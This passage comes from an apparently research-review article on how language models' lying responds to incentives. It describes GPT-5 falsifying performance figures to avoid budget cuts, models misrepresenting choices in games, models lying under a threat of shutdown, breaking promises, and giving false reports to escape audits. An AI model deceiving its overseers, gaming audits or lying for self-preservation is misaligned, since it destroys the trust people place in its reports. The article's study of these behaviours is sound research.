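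The researcher varied the proposed new budget for the domestic team from $0 to $6 million in steps of $0.5 million, and ran each of the 13 conditions 50 times. Proposals below $3 million were cuts, which went through unless the model reported at least 90 percent. Proposals above $3 million were increases, which went through only if it reported at least that much. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each report inflated the figure, and the researcher checked some judgements by hand.

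In this design, the prompt contains the truth, so a false figure is unlikely to be confabulation. The same false figure also works at every budget, so the gain changes while the lie stays the same. In the hybrid reporting game of Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia, a sender could gain more only by exaggerating more, so the sender's reluctance to lie may have grown along with the gain.

GPT-5 lied at approximately these rates:

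| Change in budget at stake | Lied to prevent a cut | Lied to secure an increase |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 28% | 2% |
| $1.5 million | 40% | 12% |
| $2 million | 44% | 14% |
| $2.5 million | 60% | 20% |
| $3 million | 64% | 20% |

Both columns look like graded responses. The rate rises from 28 to 64 percent when the team faces a cut, with three values in between, and from 2 to 20 percent when it could win an increase. But each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the exact shape of either curve is uncertain.

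Two control conditions indicate that GPT-5 lied to influence the decision. It never inflated the figure when the budget was going to stay at $3 million, or when the firm proposed to cut the budget to nothing but the prompt gave no sign that the self-evaluation would affect the decision. The second control is more informative because it involved the largest possible loss. If the threat of a cut or the role itself had been enough to produce false figures, some should have appeared in that condition.

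The researcher also read a sample of the runs the judge had marked as dishonest. In about half, the model simply gave a false figure. In the others, it invented a "blended" or "adjusted" figure, a more evasive lie. A report that gave the true figure but misled the reader in some other way would have counted as honest, so the rates may understate deception overall.

The researcher tested Claude Sonnet 4.0 only at the smallest and largest changes. It lied more than GPT-5 overall, and it also lied more when the stakes were larger and when the lie would prevent a cut. In several runs, though, it reported a figure just below the bar, such as 89.6 percent. That is hard to reconcile with a careful weighing of gain against risk, because such a lie has a downside and brings no gain. Perhaps the model treated the bar as approximate and a figure just under it as less suspicious, or perhaps it made a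 mistake.

The experiment covers one scenario, one assigned goal and a narrow range of stakes. Nobody knows whether GPT-5's lying rate would level off or approach 100 percent if the budgets were much larger. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, did not show the effect. The prompt stated no chance of being caught, so the results show how lying responds to the gain but not how a model balances the gain against the risk.

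### Losses and gains

GPT-5 lied far more often to prevent a budget cut than to secure an increase of the same size, and about three times as often for amounts of $1.5 million or more. The decision rule cannot explain this, because G, the gain from an undetected lie, is the difference between the budget with the lie and the budget without it. G is $1 million whether the lie prevents a $1 million cut or secures a $1 million increase.

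One possible explanation is that each extra dollar is worth less to a team the more money it already has. Losing $1 million out of $3 million might hurt more than gaining another $1 million would help. To test this, the researcher assumed that the value of a budget grows with its logarithm, so every doubling adds the same value. On that assumption, a cut from $3 million to $2 million matters as much as an increase from $3 million to $4.5 million, because both change the budget by a factor of 1.5. But GPT-5 lied 28 percent of the time to prevent that cut and 12 percent of the time to secure that increase. It also lied 40 percent of the time to prevent the budget from being halved and 20 percent of the time to get it doubled, which should matter equally too.

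Matching the changes by value instead of by dollars therefore shrinks the gap by 8 to 10 percentage points and leaves 16 to 20 points unexplained. As the researcher acknowledges, this does not rule out diminishing value, because value might diminish faster than logarithmically. If the value of a budget B is −1/B, for example, a cut from $3 million to $2 million matters as much as an increase from $3 million to $6 million, since 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/3 − 1/6. The rates for those two changes were 28 and 20 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

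A further test avoids the problem by changing the starting budget. The domestic team began with $4 million and would be cut to $3 million unless the lie worked. A team that started with $3 million and could rise to $4 million faced the same two possible final budgets. GPT-5 lied in 26 percent of runs to prevent the cut and in 2 percent to secure the increase. An account that considers only the final budget cannot explain this difference, however quickly value diminishes, so the model must have responded to the starting point.

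People also tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion, and GPT-5 may have learned this from human writing. That would fit the first part of the training argument better than the second. GPT-5 may instead have learned that lying in self-defence is more acceptable than lying to get ahead, or its safety training may have concentrated on lies told to get ahead. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could also have contributed. GPT-5 might have suspected a test more often when the prompt offered it an increase, and behaved better in those runs as a result.

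Two larger studies disagree about whether a promised benefit or a threatened harm has more effect. *DecepEval* (2026) measured deceptive reporting by nine models in tasks that required software tools. Incentives produced the highest rates in eight of the nine, while pressure produced the lowest rates in all seven models not made by DeepSeek. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, found that pressure had the larger effect. Its overall rate of active deception was 50 percent in the basic condition, 56 percent with a reward and 68 percent under pressure. For one model, GLM-5.2, a reward lowered the rate from 62.5 to 49 percent.

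Neither study compares a gain with a loss of the same size, so neither can confirm or refute the pattern in GPT-5. A strongly worded threat may produce more deception than a mild promise simply because it is stronger. Still, the disagreement between the two studies suggests that the larger effect of losses in the budget experiment may not hold in other tasks.

### Dilemmas with a rising cost of honesty

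Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, increased the stakes in steps across many situations. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of $1,000, $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $50,000 or $100,000.

The researchers asked each model to choose between an honest option and a deceptive one, labelled A and B, then read the probability the model assigned to each letter. This gives an exact probability for a particular prompt, whereas counting lies over 50 runs gives only an estimate. They tested open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, all much smaller than GPT-5.

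When the models had to answer at once, they gave the honest option the higher probability about 80 percent of the time. That probability tended to fall as the loss from being honest grew. This agrees with the budget experiment and covers a much wider range of situations. However, the models were advising somebody else, and a model that recommends deception might not lie on its own behalf. An average over many dilemmas can also fall gradually even if the model's answer to each one changes abruptly.

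### Games in which lying is useful or pointless

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models in two-player games and registered their predictions in advance. The model chose one of two options and then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. Nothing in the prompt told the model to deceive. The researchers counted a message as a misrepresentation if it named the option the model had not chosen.

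The researchers compared three sets of payoffs. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each player has a reason to mislead the other. In Stag Hunt, both players can get their best result by cooperating, so they have less reason to lie. In a game they called Nihilism, every payoff is zero.

They also ran a version of Matching Pennies in which the other player chose before the model wrote its message, so a false message could no longer affect the outcome. A model that lies whenever the players compete would lie just as often in this version, while a model that lies to win would stop.

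Each model played each version 144 times at temperature 1. To keep the prompt's layout from affecting the results, the researchers used 48 orderings of the rules and options, three times each.

Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in Nihilism, and significantly more often when the message could still influence the other player than when it came too late. Only four misrepresented their choice more often in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt. According to Taylor and Bergen, these are also the four models in which the effect of payoffs remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

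For six of the eleven models, it is possible to work back from the published test statistics and numbers of trials to the underlying counts. They give these rates of misrepresentation:

| Model | Matching Pennies | Matching Pennies, message too late | Nihilism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 9% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 3% |
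| GPT OSS 120B | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 19% | 8% | 1% |

These models rarely misrepresented their choice when doing so was useless, but did so in roughly a sixth to a quarter of trials, or slightly more, when it could help them. The change of order is especially good evidence of sensitivity to incentives, because the payoffs were identical in both versions. The other seven models showed no significant response to the change of order.

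The contrast with Stag Hunt may be weak because that game is a flawed baseline. Taylor and Bergen found 244 trials in which a model announced the cooperative option but took the safe one, and 66 in which it did the reverse. They suggest that the models took the safe option in case the other player did not cooperate. If so, models had some reason to misrepresent their choice in Stag Hunt too. Alternatively, models may overlook differences between payoff tables unless the differences are as obvious as a table full of zeros.

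These results don't show how lying changes as an incentive grows, because the study compares different kinds of incentive rather than different amounts of the same one. The rise from 3 percent in Nihilism to 22 percent in Matching Pennies could be gradual, or it could happen all at once at some point between the two sets of payoffs. Taylor and Bergen propose testing a series of payoff tables between Stag Hunt and Matching Pennies, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

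The intermediate rates in the table are not evidence of a graded response either. In Matching Pennies, an opponent can predict a player who always lies as easily as one who never does. The best strategy against an equally clever opponent is to lie half the time, and Taylor and Bergen note that the highest rate they observed was roughly 50 percent. Multiplying every payoff by ten would not change that strategy. The game is therefore a poor choice for measuring how models respond to larger stakes, because even a perfectly rational model would show no response.

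The study gives some support to the argument that training for results makes models more responsive to payoffs. In Matching Pennies, the Qwen and Mistral models with extra training in reasoning misrepresented their choice much more than their ordinary counterparts, and there was a wider gap between their rates of useful and useless lies. This gap also tended to be larger in models that did better on separate reasoning tests. The evidence is only a correlation, because the reasoning models also had more training of other kinds.

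### Responding to payoffs without weighing a lie

A model can respond to payoffs without comparing the benefit of a lie with its cost. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied models that made public promises in a game and could then break them. Most models that broke a promise did not acknowledge it in their written reasoning. They chose the option with the higher payoff, apparently without taking the promise into account. The paper calls this "unreflective payoff optimization" but notes that a model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

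In the decision rule, such a model acts as though the lying cost, c, were zero. Its rate of false statements could still rise with the gain, because larger payoff differences are easier to detect. But trying to strengthen the model's preference for honesty might achieve little if the model has not recognized that honesty is at issue. Reminding it of the promise might work better.

The written reasoning in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas does not show a clear weighing of costs and benefits either. The researchers took reasoning by Gemma 3 27B, removed the part that revealed the decision, and had another model predict what Gemma had decided. The predictions were about 97 percent accurate when Gemma recommended honesty, but only about 53 percent accurate, close to chance, when it recommended deception. Much of the reasoning consisted of balanced lists of pros and cons. In a looser test, which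 sometimes left the decision visible, accuracy for deceptive recommendations was between 70 and 81 percent, depending on the model.

Yuan and colleagues also found that models usually became more honest when they reasoned before answering, and more so the longer they reasoned. If reasoning mainly helped a model work out which option would gain it more, it would be more likely to make the model less honest in dilemmas where honesty means giving up a lot. Models were still less honest when honesty meant giving up more, but the effect of reasoning suggests that this was not the result of careful calculation.

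### Whether higher stakes mean more lying elsewhere

The main objection to the graded view is that a response found in one scenario may disappear or reverse in another. An appendix to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with one model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers collected prompts from several existing tests of deception, had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with how deceptively Llama had behaved.

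Llama deceived more when the stakes were higher in a test called AI Liar and in one that gave it a reason to underperform deliberately. There was no clear relationship between stakes and deception in a role-playing test or in one that pressed the model to contradict what it believed. In a test called AI Audit, where Llama could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, it deceived less when the stakes were higher. It was more likely to report more serious violations.

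McKenzie and colleagues call these results very unclear, with good reason. They compared different prompts instead of changing one number in the same prompt, so the high-stakes prompts may have differed from the others in many ways besides the stakes. Their ratings also measured how serious the consequences of a situation were, not how much Llama stood to gain. A more serious violation may give a model more reason to hide it, but hiding it would also do more harm to other people.

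The reversal in AI Audit is compatible with the graded view because "higher stakes" can mean a larger gain for the liar or a larger loss for the person deceived. Gneezy's senders lied more when their own gain rose but less when the receiver's loss rose. But if the view allows higher stakes to increase lying, decrease it or leave it unchanged, it cannot be used to predict lying in a new scenario until someone specifies who gains and who loses. The results for Llama do not disprove the view, but they show that a curve from one scenario cannot simply be applied to another.

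One experiment by Casey and colleagues gives a hint about how models respond to other players' losses. In their game, four agents choose among three rooms with food and one "death room," which only one agent can identify. In 392 ordinary runs, that agent deceived the others 73 percent of the time, usually by keeping quiet or steering someone into the room rather than by making a false statement. In a second version, the researchers used the prompt to tell the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, but did not change the points that anyone could win.

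Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 100 to 76 percent, while the rates of the other seven models tested stayed within 10 points of their original values. Most of the models thus responded little to the more serious harm, unlike Gneezy's senders, though they may not have treated death in a game as real harm.

Changing a prompt's wording without changing the payoffs can also have large effects. When Taylor and Bergen added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to Matching Pennies, eight of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly less often. GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell from 16 percent of trials to zero. In a follow-up, Llama 3 70B also misrepresented its choice significantly less often when the prompt stated more explicitly what the other player knew. Curves from different scenarios will therefore be hard to compare unless experimenters keep the rest of the prompt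 as similar as possible. A better test of the graded view would repeat the budget steps in several scenarios and vary the model's own gain separately from the harm to others.

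## The view that lying switches on and off

In several experiments, a single change to the prompt took a model from almost never giving a false answer to giving one very often. People often confuse two explanations for such a jump.

In a break-even switch, the model works out which answer has the highest payoff and nearly always gives it. Its lying rate jumps at the break-even point, so changing the amounts at stake moves the jump. In a cue switch, the lying rate jumps when a phrase in the prompt changes how the model interprets its task, for instance from playing a guessing game to escaping a threat. Changing the amounts has little effect on this jump.

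If a model lies only when it expects to gain more from lying than from honesty, more checks or harsher penalties should prevent lies as soon as they make honesty the slightly better option. They might do nothing if the lying is instead triggered by a cue, and a harmless-looking change of wording could then set it off.

Lying switched on and off almost perfectly with the payoffs in only one experiment, which showed the model the payoffs and told it to choose the largest. The best evidence that a cue can switch lying on is a steep rise in lying after a threat of shutdown. But the threat also increases what the model stands to lose, so the rise may be a response to the larger loss rather than to the cue.

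### Choosing the report with the highest printed reward

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five models to explain their answers by rating, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question had influenced the answer. In a question about which of two candidates a manager will hire, the parts include the candidates' race and gender, their punctuality and the job requirements. To check a rating, the researchers replaced that part of the question three times and asked again each time. If the answer changed once, the measured influence was one third.

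They could check only some of the ratings, and they compared two policies for choosing which. Under the proportional policy, they were more likely to check a part the higher the model rated its importance, and they never checked a part it rated 0. Under the report-independent policy, every part had the same fixed chance of a check. Under both policies, the model lost points equal to the squared difference between each checked rating and the measured influence.

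Three replacements measure influence only roughly, so even a truthful rating loses some points on average. Suppose that two parts of a question matter, that replacing either one changes the answer half the time, and that the researchers check one of the two. The truthful rating is 0.5 for each. The average squared error of the measurement is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083, and the expected losses are these:

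| Report | Proportional policy | Report-independent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful: both parts rated 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| False: both parts rated 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

The false report is never checked under the proportional policy. Under the report-independent policy, its penalty is 0.333, because the rating is wrong by 0.5 and the square of that error, 0.25, is added to the measurement error. A player who cares only about points will therefore lie under the proportional policy, by denying that anything mattered, and tell the truth under the report-independent one.

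For each question, the models chose from a menu of ready-made reports. The options were the truthful report, reports that rated everything 0, everything high, or everything the same, and several mixtures. The menu was the same under both policies. In one condition, the prompt also showed each report's expected reward and included an instruction to pick the report with the highest.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models switched "almost deterministically" in this condition. The models overwhelmingly chose the all-zero report under the proportional policy and the truthful one under the report-independent policy. The five models were Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper pools their choices and gives no separate rates, so one model may have been less consistent than the others.

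This switch is about as sharp as possible, but it follows almost directly from the prompt. A model can follow an instruction to pick the largest number in a list without deciding anything about honesty. An equally sharp switch would be more informative if the prompt had listed the same rewards but instructed the models to explain their answers accurately.

It's also uncertain how many of the false reports were lies. A model can hardly believe that nothing in a question affected its answer, so the all-zero report is probably a lie. But models are often mistaken about what influenced them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash once attributed an answer to one paragraph out of ten, when changing any of the ten would have changed the answer. Models also gave false ratings when they had nothing to gain. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked which of two job candidates, Helen or John, was good at maths, it rated the influence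 of gender as 0, although its answer changed when the researchers changed the candidates' gender.

Testing two policies can't show where a model switches between lying and telling the truth. Zhang and colleagues describe a mixed policy that would make this possible, in which the checker reserves a share of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the ratings. In their worked example, the loss from the truthful report is always 0.083, while the loss from the all-zero report is 0.333 times the reserved share, so the two are equal when the share is 25 percent. A model that switches at the break-even point should deny everything below that share and tell the truth above it. For a question with other influences, it should switch at a different share.

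The researchers tried the mixed policy only on an ideal player, a program that computed the best possible report. For almost all their questions, reserving 10 percent of the checks was enough to make telling the truth a better strategy than denying everything. To find a language model's switching point, an experimenter would have to test several shares below 10 percent and see whether the switching point changes with the break-even share from question to question.

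### When the model has to work out the payoffs

In another condition, the prompt described the checking policy but left out the expected rewards. The models still had to choose the report that would earn the most, but had to infer which one that was. They responded much less to the policy and chose the truthful report much less often.

This weaker response probably arose because the models couldn't work out how the policy affected their reward. The calculation isn't obvious, since it requires noticing that a check deducts points even when the rating is accurate. A preference for honesty doesn't explain the response. If the models had defaulted to the truth whenever no printed number gave them a reason to lie, they would have chosen the truthful report more often.

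Experience made the models somewhat more responsive to the incentive. In a further experiment, they gave their own ratings over several rounds and saw their score after each. They denied more influences under the proportional policy, as expected from the incentive. The difference was clearer when the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, played 20 rounds. It appeared early and stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues treat these results only as evidence of the effect's direction. Laske's human senders also began to respond to audits after several rounds of feedback, though the models were explicitly told to maximise their total.

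The contrast between the two conditions suggests that lying switches on abruptly when the model can easily compare the payoffs and gradually when it can't. Suppose a model always gives the answer it estimates will earn the most points, but its estimates of the advantage of lying have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. It will lie in about 69 percent of runs if lying is worth 1 point more than honesty, and in about 93 percent if lying is worth 3 points more, so its lying rate rises gradually even though it follows the same rule in every run. If the prompt states the actual advantage, the same model will lie every time in both cases.

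### A threat of shutdown in a guessing game

The main test of a changed phrase is a version of Twenty Questions. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) told a model to choose one object from a short list, such as four fruits or five planets, and stick to it. The other player asked general questions that ruled nothing out, such as whether the fruit was edible. The researchers then copied the conversation once for each object on the list. In one copy the next question was whether the object was the apple, in another whether it was the banana, and so on.

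In an ordinary game the questions come one after another, so a model's answer about the banana can depend on its earlier answer about the apple. To avoid this, the researchers copy the conversation, which they call forking, and ask each question in a separate copy at the same point in the game. An honest player answers yes in exactly one copy, so a player that answers no in all of them must have denied the object it chose.

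Forking alone wouldn't prove that the model had lied, since many of the models Huang and colleagues tested denied nearly every candidate even when nothing was at stake. But Marioriyad and colleagues had the model write its chosen object in a labelled field at every turn and included this record in each copy, so the model had made a definite choice.

The researchers compared three versions of the instructions. One gave only the rules. Another added that the model would lose if it answered yes to a question naming its object. The third added that the model would be "immediately terminated and shut down" if it lost. The percentages of games in which each model denied every object were these:

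| Model | Rules only | Losing defined | Shutdown for losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The zeros in the first column show that these models could play the game honestly and did so when nothing was at stake. The threat had a large effect on two of the three models. Losing the game had almost no effect. With about 300 games in each condition, 1.28 percent is roughly four games and 0.32 percent is one.

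An intermediate rate means that Qwen lied for some lists and not for others, not that it wavered between truth and lies in each game. The researchers set the temperature to zero and varied only the category and order of the objects on the list. At a rate of 42 percent, Qwen lied for about 126 of the 300 lists. The stakes were the same for all of them, so something unrelated to the stakes determined whether the threat worked.

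Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that how a situation is framed can be enough to produce deception. This is plausible, because human writing contains many stories in which a machine lies to avoid being switched off, and a model that recognises the situation may continue the story. But the result also fits a break-even switch, in which a model lies once the gain outweighs its reluctance to lie. If the model puts a small value on winning a game and a large one on staying in operation, the threat of shutdown raises the gain past that point, and the word "shutdown" has no special effect.

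Another difficulty is that the shutdown instructions, as printed in the paper, omit the sentence that defines losing, so the model had to infer that a yes would lose the game. The rules also made the game invalid if the model denied every object. Some models may have treated the threat as a reason to avoid saying yes, and others as a reason to follow the rules especially carefully. GPT-4o's perfect record could reflect a stronger tendency to be honest or just a different interpretation of the instructions.

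To separate the effect of mentioning shutdown from the effect of how much the model stands to lose, an experimenter could vary the stated chance of shutdown after a lost game, for example 1, 10, 50 or 100 percent. If the mention alone switches lying on, even the 1 percent version should produce most of the effect. A control could state that shutdown will follow whether the model wins or loses. Lying would then bring no benefit, so if the model still lied, the mention of shutdown would be responsible. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so the experiment would also be worth repeating with newer ones.

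### Broken promises and the size of the gain

If models simply choose the option with the highest payoff, it should matter whether lying brings a gain, but not how large the gain is. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* offers a partial check. Across six games, its nine models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of cases, often without mentioning the promises. The paper does not sort its results by the size of the gain, but for some models this breakdown can be worked out from the rules of the games.

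To give every model the same choices, the researchers assigned each one an announcement, told it what the other players had announced, and asked for its actual move. A model that broke a promise in this study was therefore going against an announcement the researchers had given it, and its instructions were to maximise the payout.

In a game called Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5. A player receives $3 for each unit of the lowest effort in the group and pays $2 for each unit of its own. If the others keep their word, a player does best by matching the lowest effort among them. A player who promised more than that gains $2 for every unit it cuts, and one who promised less gains $1 for every unit it adds. Breaking a promise can therefore gain a player from $1 to $10.

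A player's own promise and the lowest effort the others have promised can combine in 36 ways. Breaking the promise earns the player more in 30 of them, or 83 percent, and gains nothing in the other six, where the two are equal. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash broke every promise that was profitable to break and kept the rest, whether the gain was $1 or $10.

The Public Goods game gives a similar result. Each player has 5 tokens and promises to put some of them into a shared pool. In a group of three, a player gets back only half a token for each one it contributes, so a player who breaks a promise gains up to 0.5 tokens if it promised 1 and up to 2.5 if it promised 5. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B broke every one of these promises, even though this left the rest of the group worse off.

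These models don't lie more as the gain grows, because they already lie at the maximum rate for the smallest gain on offer. The decision rule predicts this for a player who calculates accurately and has almost no aversion to lying. The result doesn't show that the models are indifferent to amounts in general, since they might break a promise only occasionally for 5 cents.

The other models' results leave more room for a graded response to the size of the gain. In groups of three playing Weakest Link, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke about 18 of the 30 promises it could gain from breaking, and Qwen3-30B broke one. The published rates don't show whether the promises Claude broke were the ones with the largest gains. Even a breakdown by gain would be hard to interpret, because reducing effort brings twice the gain per unit that increasing it does. A model that broke mostly high-gain promises might just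 be more willing to do less than it promised than to do more.

Whether breaking a promise hurts the group may also matter. On average, the models broke their promises 72.9 percent of the time when doing so would help them without hurting the group, but 38.4 percent of the time when it would help them at the group's expense. Gneezy's senders also lied less when the receiver had more to lose. However, the models' two percentages come largely from different games, and some games are easier to work out than others.

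### Paying the manager

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, make the claim about sign and size directly. In their Hierarchical Game, five copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each player receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by 60 percent before the players share it equally. Every five rounds, the players elect one of themselves as manager, who can see what everyone contributed and can punish or reward them. Players can also send one another private messages between decisions.

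The researchers compared an unpaid manager with one who earned an extra 5 tokens a round. They counted private deals, most of them offers of a reward in return for a vote, per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round):

| Model | Deals, unpaid manager | Deals, paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
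| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models that had offered no deals began to offer them when the job paid a salary. That looks like a switch, though for Grok the change was only a few messages. When the job instead cost the manager 3 tokens a round, deal-making decreased.

A candidate who promises to reward cooperative players if elected may mean it, so offering a deal is not in itself lying. Both sides kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end, but a player can break a deal that it made in good faith. The study therefore shows that pay changes how models compete for a job, but not whether it changes how often they make false statements.

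Seyedin and colleagues say that it matters whether the manager's job pays or costs tokens, but not how many. Their evidence that the amount doesn't matter is thin. They tested only one salary, 5 tokens. They raised the manager's cost from 3 tokens to 5 and compared the number of private messages of all kinds for five of the six models. Claude sent 29.0 messages per 100 agent-rounds at the lower cost and 29.3 at the higher. GPT-4o's rate fell from 19.5 to 15.3 and DeepSeek's from 15.0 to 11.7, which the researchers attributed to noise between trials. A difference of 2 tokens is small for a player who can earn 32 in a round when everyone contributes fully, so this comparison could easily miss a real effect of the amount.

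Elsewhere in the study, the researchers measured false promises by comparing what players said they would contribute with what they gave. In one experiment, they changed who could see the manager's punishments without changing the amounts. When the punished player no longer learned who had imposed the punishment, the share of false promises rose from 0 to 2.0 percent for Claude, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.3 percent for Grok. Qwen's share rose only from 21.4 to 21.7 percent. The researchers ran few trials and advise caution about differences of a few points. On these figures, honesty weakened slightly under anonymity, with no abrupt switch to lying.

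### Offers that jump about as the stakes rise

The widest range of stakes in any of these studies comes from an experiment on generosity. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The dictator game is the same except that the other player can't refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, put ten models in the proposer's role with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, in tenfold steps. They ran each model about 300 times at each stake.

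Their comparison was an experiment that Andersen and colleagues published in 2011, in which Indian villagers offered a smaller share as the sum grew. A larger sum makes refusal more expensive, so the proposer can risk a lower offer. These are the average ultimatum offers of the villagers and six of the models, as percentages of the sum:

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
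| Villagers | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

(The paper's list of models gives slightly different versions for two of these, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.)

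Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one of the ten models that offered a smaller share of the stake at every step. Its average offer was about 1 rupee out of 20, 3 out of 200 and 6 out of 2,000. This is weak evidence of careful weighing, because a player who always offers about a rupee, without considering the stakes, will also offer a smaller share as the sum grows. GPT-5.1's share also fell at each step over the four stakes that the villagers faced, and rose only at 200,000 rupees.

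Most of the other models don't fit a break-even switch either, since that would produce one jump in one direction. Claude Opus went up by 14 percentage points and then down by 29. With 300 runs at each stake, chance can't explain swings of that size. Particular numbers in the prompt seem to have evoked particular answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 40 percent in every run at 200 and 2,000 rupees, and exactly 30 percent in every run at 20,000.

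Sonnet behaved even more strangely in the dictator game. It gave away exactly half of 20 or 200 rupees and exactly a fifth of 2,000. At 20,000 it gave 35 percent on average, but the published spread is exactly what we would see if half the runs gave a fifth and the other half gave half. At 200,000 it went back to always giving half. Half the prompts at each stake mentioned that the proposer already had 493 rupees, which may have made Sonnet switch from one answer to the other.

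Five of the ten models generally gave away more in the dictator game, where the other player could not refuse the offer, than in the ultimatum game, where they could. These models can't have been weighing the risk of refusal sensibly. The prompt may have added to the confusion, because it told the models to respond as if they were human but pointed out that the smallest offer would earn them the most. Nobody lied in either game, so the study is only indirect evidence about lying. It is a reason to doubt that models respond to sums of money consistently enough for their lying rate to change gradually with the amount, at least when a single prompt states each sum once.

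### How a coarse experiment turns a slope into a jump

Defenders of the graded view can reply that most of these experiments couldn't have detected a graded response even if there had been one. Zhang and colleagues tested two checking policies, and Seyedin and colleagues tested one salary. Marioriyad and colleagues tested no threats between losing a parlour game and permanent shutdown, such as a short suspension or the loss of some tools. If the budget experiment had tested only no cut and the largest cut, it would have shown a jump from 0 to 64 percent and missed the steps between.

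The way researchers count can also make a model's response look more all-or-nothing than it is. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* records each decision as the most common choice in five runs. In a yes-or-no game, a model that breaks a given promise in 80 percent of runs will appear to break it 94 percent of the time, and one that breaks it in 20 percent of runs will appear to break it 6 percent of the time. All five runs agreed in 61 percent of GPT-5's cases and 67 percent of GPT-5-mini's, so this method hid a fair amount of variation. Both models were recorded as breaking every promise when they gained by it, but they may have kept some of those promises in individual runs.

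A yes-or-no measure can hide a change in amount. Seyedin and colleagues count a player as cooperative in any round where it contributes anything. By that measure, Claude cooperated 100 percent of the time with or without public messages, but its average contribution doubled from 10 tokens to 20 when the players could send them. Counting lies has the same weakness when lies can vary in size, as they can in a reporting game.

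The models' offers in the ultimatum game are erratic but show a slight trend. When Polachek and colleagues fitted a line to each model's offers across two versions of the prompt, the share offered fell as the stakes rose for seven of the ten models. The steepest declines were about 2.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in stakes, half the villagers' 4.6. The models may therefore have a weak graded response that the jumps obscure, and averaging over many wordings and less conspicuous sums, such as 1,870 rupees instead of 2,000, might reveal it.

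Testing more closely spaced doses would show whether the lying rate rises gradually or jumps between two points, but it wouldn't remove the reversals already observed. Claude Opus's offers rose and then fell, and in a procurement experiment described in a later section, lying fell sharply and then recovered as the stated risk of being caught changed. A model that weighs gain against risk should respond in only one direction, whether gradually or all at once.

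## The view that trained honesty makes payoffs matter little

Some recent models almost never lie in tests where others lie in a quarter to a half of runs. A third view of how models respond to incentives is that training has made honesty a rule for these models rather than one factor to weigh against others. If so, their lying rate should stay near zero however large the gain or small the risk.

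The best evidence is a customer-service test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever lied to customers, even when the prompt told them to. The main doubt is whether such models are honest in general or behave well because they recognise that they are being tested.

### A rule and a very high lying cost

In the decision rule, a reluctant liar has a large lying cost, c, but still lies once the gain is large enough. A player with a rule against lying never makes the comparison. The two behave alike as long as the gain is small. Suppose that a player's lying cost is 15, that there is no risk of being caught, and that the logistic curve has a steepness of k = 1:

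| Gain | Lying rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 20 | over 99% |

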